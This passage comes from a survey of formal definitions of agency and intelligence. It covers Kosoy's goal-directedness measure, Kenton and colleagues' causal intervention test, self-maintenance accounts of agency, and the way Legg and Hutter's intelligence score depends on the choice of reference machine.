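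Counting all policies equally still scores simple habits too highly. A machine that always answers yes also follows just one of the 1,024 policies, which gives it 10 bits. If the goal "answer yes as often as possible" takes 4 bits to describe, the machine scores 6 bits, although the goal adds nothing to the description of what it does. Kosoy avoids this by giving more weight to policies with short programs. If "always yes" takes 4 bits to program, its weight is at least 1/16, so the machine gets at most 4 bits, and subtracting the 4 bits for the goal leaves nothing.

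In Kosoy's original version, the system's score starts from the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does. Kosoy then subtracts the description lengths of the goal and of the system's beliefs about its environment. Subtracting the length of the beliefs rules out interpreting a motionless system as a chess enthusiast who expects disaster if it moves, because a belief that specifies which actions are safe takes about as long to describe as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

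The measure still has a difficulty similar to the planner problem in Orseau and colleagues' calculation. A short program can search for the best policy for any given goal and environment. Its length is the combined length of the goal and environment descriptions plus a fixed amount for the search, so subtracting the lengths of the two descriptions leaves only the fixed amount. No system could score more than that in an environment that a computer can simulate, however hard the goal was to achieve.

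Kosoy's initial solution was to count computing time and memory as well as program length. In the earlier factoring task, checking an answer is quick, so the goal takes few bits, but trying every possible divisor adds almost 1,000 bits for running time. If there is no faster method, a system that solves the task scores close to 1,000 bits.

Kosoy later concluded that program length alone can work if the system has to do well in a mixture of all computable environments, as AIXI does. No computer can calculate that mixture exactly, so the short search program cannot find the best policy for it. As a result, only an incomputable policy can have an infinite score.

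A thermostat has little room to score well because it has few possible policies. Suppose its sensor distinguishes only "cold" and "warm", and it can turn the heating on or off. It then has four possible policies: always on, always off, on only when cold, and on only when warm. Only "on only when cold" keeps the room near the setting, so if the four count equally, its share is 1/4, which gives 2 bits before subtracting the length of the goal's description. If the goal takes 3 bits to describe, the score is −1. A goal that every policy achieves would score slightly higher, because it gives 0 bits but has a very short description. Running the thermostat for longer can raise its score under MEG but not under this measure, which counts its policy only once.

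These penalties deal with contrived goals more thoroughly than MEG's restriction on the target does, but they make the score much harder to calculate, because the tester would have to compare the system with every other policy and search through every possible goal. The score also depends on the language used to measure description length. This matters most for a system like the thermostat, where a difference of 2 or 3 bits decides whether the score is above zero.

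Even a perfect calculation would give the same score to systems that behave identically. Block's look-up table would score the same as any planner whose responses it had copied, because the comparison uses the shortest program that performs as well, whatever is inside the machine. Orseau and colleagues would also classify the two in the same way. Anyone who thinks that only the planner is an agent must distinguish them by something other than behaviour.

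## Agency as a matter of causes or organisation

A system can, by accident, behave exactly as it would if it had a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as much as any rock could, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. Both may be doing the best possible thing, so telling them apart requires asking what they would do if the world worked differently, as well as watching what they do.

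Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

### The intervention test

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can step left or right, but the squares are icy, so it reaches the square it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$), and stepping left gets it 30% of the time.

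```
  +-----------------------------+
  v                             |
 rule <-------- ice        cheese odds
  |              |              |
  v              v              v
choice ----> position -----> reward
```

The bottom row of the diagram shows a single round, in which the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects the reward. Each event has a mechanism above it, which determines how the event comes about. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing. The test is whether any arrows lead into that rule.

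1. Change one mechanism, such as the cheese odds, and hold the others fixed. Let the mouse play many rounds under the new odds, because it can only adapt to a change that it has a chance to notice.
2. Once it has finished learning, see whether its rule has changed. If so, draw an arrow from the cheese odds to the rule. Then do the same for the ice.
3. Disconnect the choice from its consequences, for instance by putting the mouse in the same square whatever it chooses. If its rule no longer responds to the cheese odds, the earlier response was for the sake of the consequences, and the choice counts as a decision.
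4. To find the goal, disconnect each event from whatever follows it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing follows the reward, and the mouse still responds to the cheese odds, so the reward is the goal.

Now replace the mouse with a clockwork toy that always steps right. The table shows how often each gets the cheese.

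| Chance of not slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Best step | Mouse that adapts | Clockwork toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | 70% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | 70% | 70% |

In the original setting, the toy and the mouse behave identically. The toy's rule stays the same in every row, so no arrows lead into it, and the test finds no decision or goal. The tester should change one mechanism at a time because changing both at once, as in the last row, leaves the best step where it was, and the mouse would look as rigid as the toy.

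Kenton and colleagues prove that the test identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents always make the best choice available, which rules out a mouse that adapts clumsily. Another is that only an agent's decisions respond to their consequences in the way the test detects. The proof cannot persuade someone who doubts that this kind of response is enough for agency, because they will reject that assumption.

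The test can still expose mistakes about what a system is trying to influence. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would therefore adapt to how it influences people, which the proposal's original diagram did not show.

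### Thermostats and frozen weights

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

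The same reasoning applies to the rock if a plumber chose it to fit the pipe. The plumber and the rock together would adapt to a wider pipe, but it would be odd to credit the rock with adapting. A positive result for a system and its creator together does not show that the system has a goal of its own.

Trained AI models raise the same issue. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and developers often freeze them afterwards. Kenton and colleagues class the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but they say the frozen policy is generally not an agent.

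Another of their examples implies that there are exceptions. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options that pay out at different rates, like a gambler with a row of slot machines. Its code never changes, but its later choices depend on its earlier winnings. If the odds change, the algorithm settles on a different machine, so the test classes its choice as a decision.

Two frozen networks could differ in the same way. Suppose one learned to walk right in a single grid, and it keeps trying to walk right after someone reverses the controls. The other trained in many grids, some with reversed controls, and learned to try a move, see where it ended up and adjust, so it adapts when its actions have different effects. A model with frozen weights may therefore be an agent by this test or not. To find out, the tester has to let the model discover the change, or describe it if the model can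 read, and then see whether its choices change.

In Legg and Hutter's sense, neither network's policy changes, because a policy already covers every possible history. Kenton and colleagues' test concerns the policy a system settles on after it has had time to learn. Block's look-up table could also pass this test if it had copied a system that adapts, because some of its rows would cover histories with reversed controls. The test covers how a system would behave in other circumstances, but not its internal workings.

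### Which variables, and which mechanisms

The results depend on which variables the tester includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer that someone builds from a blueprint. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues consider these results reasonable, since somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer.

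The number of agents the test finds can also depend on how the diagram is drawn. In one common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The test finds two agents if the diagram shows the actor and the critic separately, but only one if it combines them.

MacDermott, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the theory never says what makes something a mechanism. One can describe the mouse's situation with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only when those variables are included. They also call the test theoretical rather than practical. Their own measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, does not use mechanisms, but it would give the mouse and the clockwork toy the same score in the original setting.

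### Rules that change with use

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also look for a rule that changes, but they do not ask whether it changes because of its consequences. They want a test that applies equally to software, electronics and living neurons. Outward performance can mislead, they argue, since even the best poker player may lose with bad cards. They therefore sort systems by how they turn an input $I$ into a response $R$, with $\varepsilon$ for random noise:

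$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Class I:}\quad & R_t = \alpha_t I_t + \varepsilon_t \\
\text{Class II:}\quad & R_t = \mathcal{T}[I_t] + \varepsilon_t \\
\text{Class III:}\quad & R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)
\end{aligned}$$

A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input by a factor $\alpha_t$ that does not depend on the input, so anyone who knew the factor could recover the input from the response, apart from the noise. A Class II system can have a memory and can transform its input irreversibly, but its rule $\mathcal{T}$ is fixed. In a Class III system, each response helps determine the next rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all are.

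Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it has already received. The Class III device was a memristor that also adjusted its sensitivity according to its recent activity. They fed each device a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured how strongly the output followed the input in successive four-second windows. This measure stayed constant for the Class I device, settled to a constant for the ordinary memristor, and rose markedly for the adaptive one.

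The Class I device was a thermostat that a timer switched between two settings whatever the input. An ordinary thermostat does not fit Class I well, because nobody can work out its input from its output. The heating could be on whether the room is at 10 degrees or 15. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in Class II. In either class, a thermostat with a fixed rule would fail their condition for agency.

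The boundary between the upper two classes matters more and is harder to draw. Kagan and colleagues treat a change in an ordinary memristor's resistance as a change of state under a fixed rule, while they treat a change in the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as a change in the rule. But one could equally count sensitivity as part of the device's state, since a fixed set of equations describes how it changes. Kagan and colleagues also place recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, in Class III. If such a network's weights are frozen, only its state changes, which seems to make it Class II. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem with mechanisms.

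Even with a clear boundary, passing would be weak evidence of agency, because a single electrical component can pass. The hierarchy is more useful for ruling out systems than for identifying agents.

### Agents that maintain themselves

A system can adapt to the consequences of its actions and change its own rule while working entirely towards somebody else's goal. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, holds that such a system is not an agent. The paper draws on a tradition in biology and cognitive science that starts from how living things maintain themselves, and it sets three conditions for agency.

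The first condition is individuality, meaning that the system itself determines where it ends and its environment begins. A desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because it suits us to group them, whereas a cell produces the membrane that encloses it. The argument for this condition is that if every individual needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. But this regress shows only that some individuals must define themselves, so a robot whose boundary we draw might still be an agent.

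They call the second condition interactional asymmetry: the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in almost the same way. They settle on the ability to change the conditions of the interaction:

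$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

In the first two equations, the system's state $S$ and the environment's state $E$ affect each other under a set of conditions $Q$. In the third, the system can change one or more of those conditions, $p$, during some period $T$. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces standing on solid ground with free fall, and gravity then causes the descent.

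The third condition is normativity, which requires goals or norms that come from the system itself. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a cell can fail to take in enough food. Because a cell falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself, some outcomes are good or bad for it, whatever an observer might want. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
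|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues define agency relative to a particular interaction with the environment, so the "No" for the tremor applies only to the tremor movements. The same person is an agent when reaching for a cup.

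Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss plants or chess programs, but their conditions give fairly clear results for both. A plant builds and repairs its own tissues. It needs light to survive, and it changes its exposure by growing towards the light. It is therefore a good candidate for agency, though they leave open how to treat useful responses that operate independently of the rest of the organism, such as reflexes. If growth towards light works this way, it is less clearly an action of the whole plant.

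A chess program fails the third condition, because its designers decided that it should win, and losing does nothing to it. It also fails the first, because its parts do not produce or sustain one another. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside. AIXI does not count as an agent on this account, because its reward comes from the environment and its continued existence does not depend on that reward.

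This account's greatest strength is that it gives a reason to prefer one goal over another. Any behaviour fits some goal, which is a difficulty for behavioural measures. A bacterium that swims into poison behaves exactly as if its goal were to reach poison, but on this account it has made a mistake, because the poison destroys the organisation that produces its behaviour. The observer does not have to choose a goal or compare the lengths of descriptions.

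Barandiaran and colleagues' account also conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' intervention test. A bacterium with a fixed response would keep swimming towards its food even if the food became poisonous, so it would fail the test unless the test included the evolution of the species. A program that learns to win whatever game its owner chooses can pass the test but does not meet the account's conditions for agency.

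### Does agency require life?

One objection is that this makes agency a matter of being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that life is not necessary for agency, though it is sufficient, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions to survive. The processes that sustain one another could be patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices instead of chemical reactions. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions do not mention life, and uses this approach to argue that groups and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the account from the simplest cell-like systems to human autonomy.

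The reply answers the objection as stated, but a version of it remains. Even if agency does not require life, on this account it still requires something like self-maintenance, yet a hunger striker acts against their own survival and is plainly an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that the strike sustains something else, such as the coherence of the person's commitments. But once habits and commitments count, an observer has many possible norms to choose from, and the account loses some of its advantage over behavioural measures.

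A chess program whose prize money paid for its electricity would be another hard case. It would have something to lose, as Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, but its parts would still not sustain one another, so it would probably fail the first condition. If engineers added machinery that used the winnings to repair the computer, it would become a much better candidate for agency, even though it would choose its moves in exactly the same way. That will seem strange to someone who thinks agency lies in how a system chooses its actions.

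### The ready-made agent

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, apply similar ideas to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. They object that "an agent's ability to achieve goals" assumes an agent that already exists, with a clear boundary and a settled goal. But evolution and development have to form the agent first, and its goals may take shape gradually as it interacts with the world. A goal amounts to a problem to solve, so the definition applies only after somebody has identified the problem.

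Weinbaum and Veitas argue that testing an agent on every possible goal would not help, because whatever serves some goals works against others. They locate "open-ended intelligence" in the process that forms agents and goals. They draw on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of individuation, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. In their example, two people who disagree keep affecting each other as they argue. If the two reach an understanding, they form a system that has its own stability and that neither could have specified in advance.

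Weinbaum and Veitas are right that Legg and Hutter's framework takes the agent's boundary for granted, so it cannot represent a system that gradually becomes separate from its surroundings. But Legg and Hutter's environments can respond to the whole history of the interaction, so a computable environment can contain another learner, including one whose aims change in response to the first agent's actions. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore go too far when they claim that the definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents whose goals emerge during the interaction.

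Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative is also very broad. They regard evolution as a prime example of general intelligence and attribute a limited form of intelligence to stars, rivers and buildings. They offer no score and describe their concept as "one that can never be spoken of clearly". The concept identifies a question that Legg and Hutter's measure leaves out, but it cannot replace that measure.

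### What a tester would need

To apply Kenton and colleagues' account, a tester has to change what the system's actions lead to, let it learn about the change, and compare its choices before and after. Disconnecting the actions from their effects then shows whether the system was responding to those effects. This is feasible for software in a simulation, where the tester can rerun the same situation many times. To include the process that created the system, the tester would have to retrain the system in the changed environment or find out what its designers would have done in that environment.

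To apply Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy, a tester needs a long record of a system's inputs and outputs, and looks for changes in how the outputs depend on the inputs. Such changes are not conclusive, because a component might drift as it warms up or wears out. A better check would give identical copies of the system different histories, then feed them the same input and compare their outputs.

To apply Barandiaran and colleagues' account, a tester has to look inside the system, find out which processes keep one another going, disturb them, and see whether the system's activity helps to restore them. A record of chess moves does not provide this information. For a plant, the tester could vary the light and measure whether the plant's response helps to maintain its tissues. Weinbaum and Veitas do not offer a test, but studying open-ended intelligence would mean observing a system while its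 boundary and goals are still forming.

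## Does the ranking depend on the reference machine?

Legg and Hutter's score uses program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. They left the choice of machine open, and later results showed that this choice can move an agent from one end of the ranking to the other.

### A constant that matters

The usual reason for not worrying about the reference machine is the bound described earlier, known as the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a number $c$ such that, for every string $x$:

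$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

Here $c$ is the length of the longer of the two programs that let the machines simulate each other. A constant of 100 bits is negligible for a very long string, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 100 bits can change that weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, in either direction.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual safeguard in this branch of mathematics is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Rankings of agents do not hold for every machine, as a small change to the earlier toy case shows. Suppose a second machine swaps the code lengths of the "up" game and chess, so that chess takes 2 bits and the "up" game takes 5.

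| Policy | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Random | 0.1875 | 0.078 |
| Learner | 0.3375 | 0.141 |
| Chess specialist | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| Perfect in all three | 0.406 | 0.406 |

Among the imperfect policies, the chess specialist moves from last place to first, and the policy that always chooses "up" drops from second place to last, even though no code length changes by more than 3 bits. The perfect policy keeps its place because no other policy beats it in any of the three games. But no policy can be perfect in every computable environment, since some environments reward the same first move that others punish.

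The constant matters much less in prediction. When a program predicts a computable sequence of digits using weights of this kind, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the reference machine adds a fixed number of mistakes, and the program then recovers because it sees the correct digit after every guess. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial weights make it avoid an action, it may never learn that the action was good.

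### Hibbard's results

In 2008 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed how far a badly chosen machine could distort the measure. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment $\mu$ and any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score satisfies:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi + \varepsilon$$

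We can build such a machine from an ordinary one by making the one-digit program "1" produce $\mu$, which gives $\mu$ a weight of 1/2. Every ordinary program still works, but only with $n+1$ zeros in front of it, so all the other environments together weigh no more than $2^{-n}$. If $\mu$ is chess and $n$ is 10, a perfect chess player scores at least 0.5. An agent that excels at everything else but earns nothing at chess scores less than 0.001.

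Hibbard also applied this result to AIXI. An environment can store a finite table of AIXI's possible behaviour over the first $n$ steps, give AIXI no reward during those steps and give some other agent the full reward. On a reference machine that gives this environment a high weight, the other agent can outrank AIXI. AIXI still has the top score on the machine used to define it.

Weighting environments equally is one way to avoid favouring a few of them. Hibbard tried this with environments that have a finite number of states. Each environment is defined by a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every combination of state and action. Tables with the same number of states have equal weight, and the number of states is limited, so there are finitely many tables. The weights therefore don't have to shrink as environments become more complex, and could even grow. In the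 shorter version published in 2009, Hibbard gave a reason for wanting this, which the paper's reviewers had discouraged. Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs in Legg and Hutter's measure are questions, and longer questions are arguably harder.

However, Hibbard proved a No Free Lunch theorem for equally weighted environments. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1. For each environment in which a particular action in a particular state earns 1, there is another that is identical except that the action earns 0 there. An agent cannot tell the two apart before it takes that action, and it never returns to that state to use what it learned. The same holds at every step, so every agent averages 0.5.

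Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition about states, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning to exactly the same state. Learning is useless in this model because, with equal weights, the past carries no information about the future. Legg and Hutter reply to the usual No Free Lunch theorem that their weights are unequal. The same reply works here, but it requires someone to choose the weights.

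Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, using numbers for actions and observations, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum prevents one very short program from dominating the score. Numerical operations make it easier to write environments that respond smoothly to an agent's actions, as the physical world often does, so an agent can learn from situations that are similar but not identical. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, again argues for finite models on the grounds that our universe is finite.

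This is a reasonable basis for a test, but the ranking still depends on the language. If one language has a built-in library for board games and another has one for simulating fluids, different environments will have short programs in each. Hibbard accepts that a useful measure depends on how its weights abstract from our world, which is close to Goertzel's view that the weights should reflect the environments an agent is likely to meet.

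### Punishing departures from a policy

Leike and Hutter went further in 2015 and showed that a suitable reference machine can make almost any policy look intelligent. They used the version of the measure with discounted rewards. Their theorems are about "universal mixtures", which combine all computable environments and give each one a positive weight. They treat choosing a mixture as equivalent to choosing a reference machine.

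Their central theorem states that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which $\pi$'s next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has so far acted as $\pi$ would and can still expect a value above $\varepsilon$ from $\pi$ under $\xi$.

The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives no reward ever again. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". They then combine the two:

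$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ sees the same things in $\nu$ as in $\xi$, so it never gets evidence against $\nu$, and its confidence in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it departs from $\pi$, only $\xi$ can still give reward, so its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the agent can expect no more than 0.091 if it departs from $\pi$ and more than 0.1 if it follows $\pi$.

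For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third digit right. An AIXI built on $\xi'$ will keep following $\pi$ and earn a third of the available reward, even though random guessing would earn half. The threat fails only if the agent gives no weight to rewards after the next one.

Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about scores:

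- Whatever machine the tester uses, someone can build an AIXI on another machine that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score.
- For any given AIXI, there is a measuring machine on which it scores at most $\varepsilon$, while the best policy scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. Almost all the weight goes to an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever otherwise. AIXI is incomputable, but its first action is a single symbol that a program can store.
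- For any computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of that machine's maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing. The maximum itself need not be close to 1.

If the agent's lifetime is limited to $m$ steps, there is even a machine on which every policy has exactly the same score. If there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, each program on this machine begins with a key of $m$ bits, one for each step. When the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All keys are equally common, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. Hibbard had suggested looking for a machine that gave all agents nearly the same score, and this one does so for agents with a limited lifetime.

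AIXI still gets the top score on its own machine, but these results make that score much less impressive. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence". They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, since an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has time to correct its initial biases. Adding exploration produces an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the machine. However, such an agent has to try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every policy does equally badly. Improving the agent also doesn't fix the measure, because the score still depends on the machine.

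### Choosing a small machine

Leike and Hutter conclude that requiring a simple reference machine, instead of the contrived ones in these proofs, merely moves the choice to a second machine. The second machine is needed to measure the first one's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that imitates the first machine on the second. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* repeats the point. Hibbard notes that Legg and Hutter had discussed limiting the reference machine's complexity.

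Markus Müller tried to remove this dependence with a random walk from machine to machine, in which a move is more likely if the current machine can imitate the next one with a short program. If the share of time spent on each machine settled into a stable distribution, the most visited machines could arguably be considered the natural ones. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

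Limiting the length of the imitating programs would not exclude all the bad machines either. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the machine that punishes departures from $\pi$ needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to imitate the punishing one, Leike and Hutter's bound consists mainly of the lengths needed to describe the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. A policy such as doing nothing adds very little to this bound.

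Agents can rank differently even on two very similar machines. If each machine can imitate the other with at most $c$ bits, an agent's score on one is between $2^{-c}$ and $2^c$ times its score on the other. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to be the same on both only if one agent's score is more than $2^{2c}$ times the other's. In the toy case, $c$ is 3, so the required factor is 64, but the learner's score was only 11 times the chess specialist's. When $c$ is 10, the required factor is about a million.

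Recent work mostly chooses the reference machine by convention. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes a fixed machine, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) keeps one fixed to compare how much work the same goal takes from different starting points. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice that people would converge on without negotiating. Everyone would use the same minimal machine and treat their preferred programming languages as background knowledge.

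Choosing the reference machine by convention offers some protection. The theorems show that for each agent there is a machine that gives it an unfair score, but a tester who commits to a machine before seeing the agents cannot pick that one on purpose. Two groups with different conventions could still rank the same agents differently without either making a mistake.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) offers a less arbitrary reference machine. It models the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent, and uses that computer as the reference. This works well for comparing agents in the same world. But Legg and Hutter wanted to compare agents across all computable worlds, and different worlds would supply different reference machines.

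Another approach is to improve on an initial choice of machine. *From Grind to Grasp* describes how Peter Sunehag and Hutter started with one machine and constructed others on which useful programs are shorter. This requires a first machine and a standard of usefulness. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that a class of natural machines, if one exists, must not allow arbitrary weights.

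### Treating reward and punishment alike

We could rule out machines with particular biases instead of looking for one natural machine. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow rewards from −1 to 1, so environments can punish agents. Every environment then has a mirror image with the opposite rewards. They call a machine symmetric if each environment has the same complexity on that machine as its mirror image, and therefore the same weight.

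Alexander and Hutter prove that any universal machine can be made symmetric, given a suitable way of writing histories as strings of digits. Every program begins with a one-bit keyword, POS or NEG. After POS the program runs as usual, and after NEG the machine reverses the sign of every reward. Some reward totals would no longer settle on a value, for instance if an environment alternated between rewards of 1 and −1 forever, so they exclude such environments.

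On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards always scores 0, because it loses in each mirror-image environment what it gains in the original. This removes the problem in the exchanged toy case. A chess specialist that always plays to win earns 1 in ordinary chess and −1 in mirror-image chess, so it scores 0 however short the code for chess is. The random policy and the policy that always chooses "up" also score 0. The extra bit halves all the weights. If the learner earns 0.9 in each of the two simple games and loses 0.1 in each mirror image, it scores 0.15 with the original code lengths and 0.063 after the exchange, beating the other three both times.

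Making the reference machine symmetric does not solve the problem for agents that respond to reward. Alexander and Hutter point out that one environment and its mirror image can still dominate the score. Suppose the pair is chess and a version of chess that rewards losing, and an opening reward shows which one is being played. A program that can play to win or to lose will then score near the top, even if it can do nothing else.

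Adding a small reward at the start of the trap lets agents distinguish it from its mirror image, and the trap still works on AIXI. A policy can then avoid the trap without making the corresponding mistake in the mirror image. If these two environments have nearly all the weight, that policy beats AIXI by about half a point or more.

Alexander and Hutter suggest that the same technique can remove other biases. For example, we could require that an environment's complexity stay the same when we swap the names of the actions. "Always up" and "always down" would then have equal scores, whereas in the original toy case one scored 0.25 and the other 0. But too much symmetry makes all agents score the same. This happens with Leike and Hutter's machine with keys, which gives equal weight to environments that differ only in how they relabel the actions, even if the relabelling changes at every step.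 Someone therefore has to decide which differences between environments should matter.

Alexander and Hutter also argue that dependence on the machine could be useful. To measure intelligence at chess, for instance, one could choose a machine on which chess environments are easy to program. This makes sense if we want a family of measures for different purposes, but we then have to give up the idea that one member of the family measures intelligence as such.

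### Letting environments vote

Two years earlier, Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) had compared agents without numerical scores. It treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin, or for a tie. The method uses no program lengths or weights, so it involves no reference machine.

Something still has to turn infinitely many votes into a result. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win. It has to satisfy four conditions:

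- The empty set does not win.
- Adding voters to a winning set leaves it a winning set.
- The voters common to any two winning sets also form a winning set.
- For any set of voters, either that set wins or everyone outside it does.

With a finite number of voters, these conditions always produce a dictator, a single voter who decides every election. If chess were the dictator in the toy case, the specialist would win. A related theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that certain reasonable requirements for voting cannot all be met without a dictator. With infinitely many voters, there are also "free" ultrafilters, which have no dictator.

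Alexander proves that a free ultrafilter ranks agents consistently, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This ranking also avoids the heavy weight that Legg and Hutter give to simple environments.

Free ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one. We could know the result of an election only if every free ultrafilter gave the same result, which happens when one agent wins in all but finitely many environments. If the voters include all the computable environments in this framework, two agents that behave differently will each win in infinitely many of them, because the environments that Leike and Hutter used to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal have infinitely many variants favouring each agent. Any infinite set of voters wins under some free ultrafilter, so the result depends on the choice of ultrafilter, much as Legg and Hutter's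 ranking depends on the choice of machine. Alexander accepts that different electorates can give different results, and suggests that they may measure different kinds of intelligence.

Another of Alexander's theorems shows that these rankings do not reward breadth, even though the comparison was inspired by success in a wide range of environments. Suppose an agent acts like a brilliant one if its first observation is an even number and like a useless one if it is odd. Either the environments that start with an even number form a winning set, or those that start with an odd number do. The agent therefore ranks level with either the brilliant agent or the useless one, and never in between.

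### Software, interpreter and world

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett traces the problem to the idea that software can be intelligent by itself. He describes a system's performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the world in which the behaviour succeeds or fails. Changing the interpreter can change the result, so a claim about the software alone is subjective. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that a separate mind controls the body through the pineal gland.

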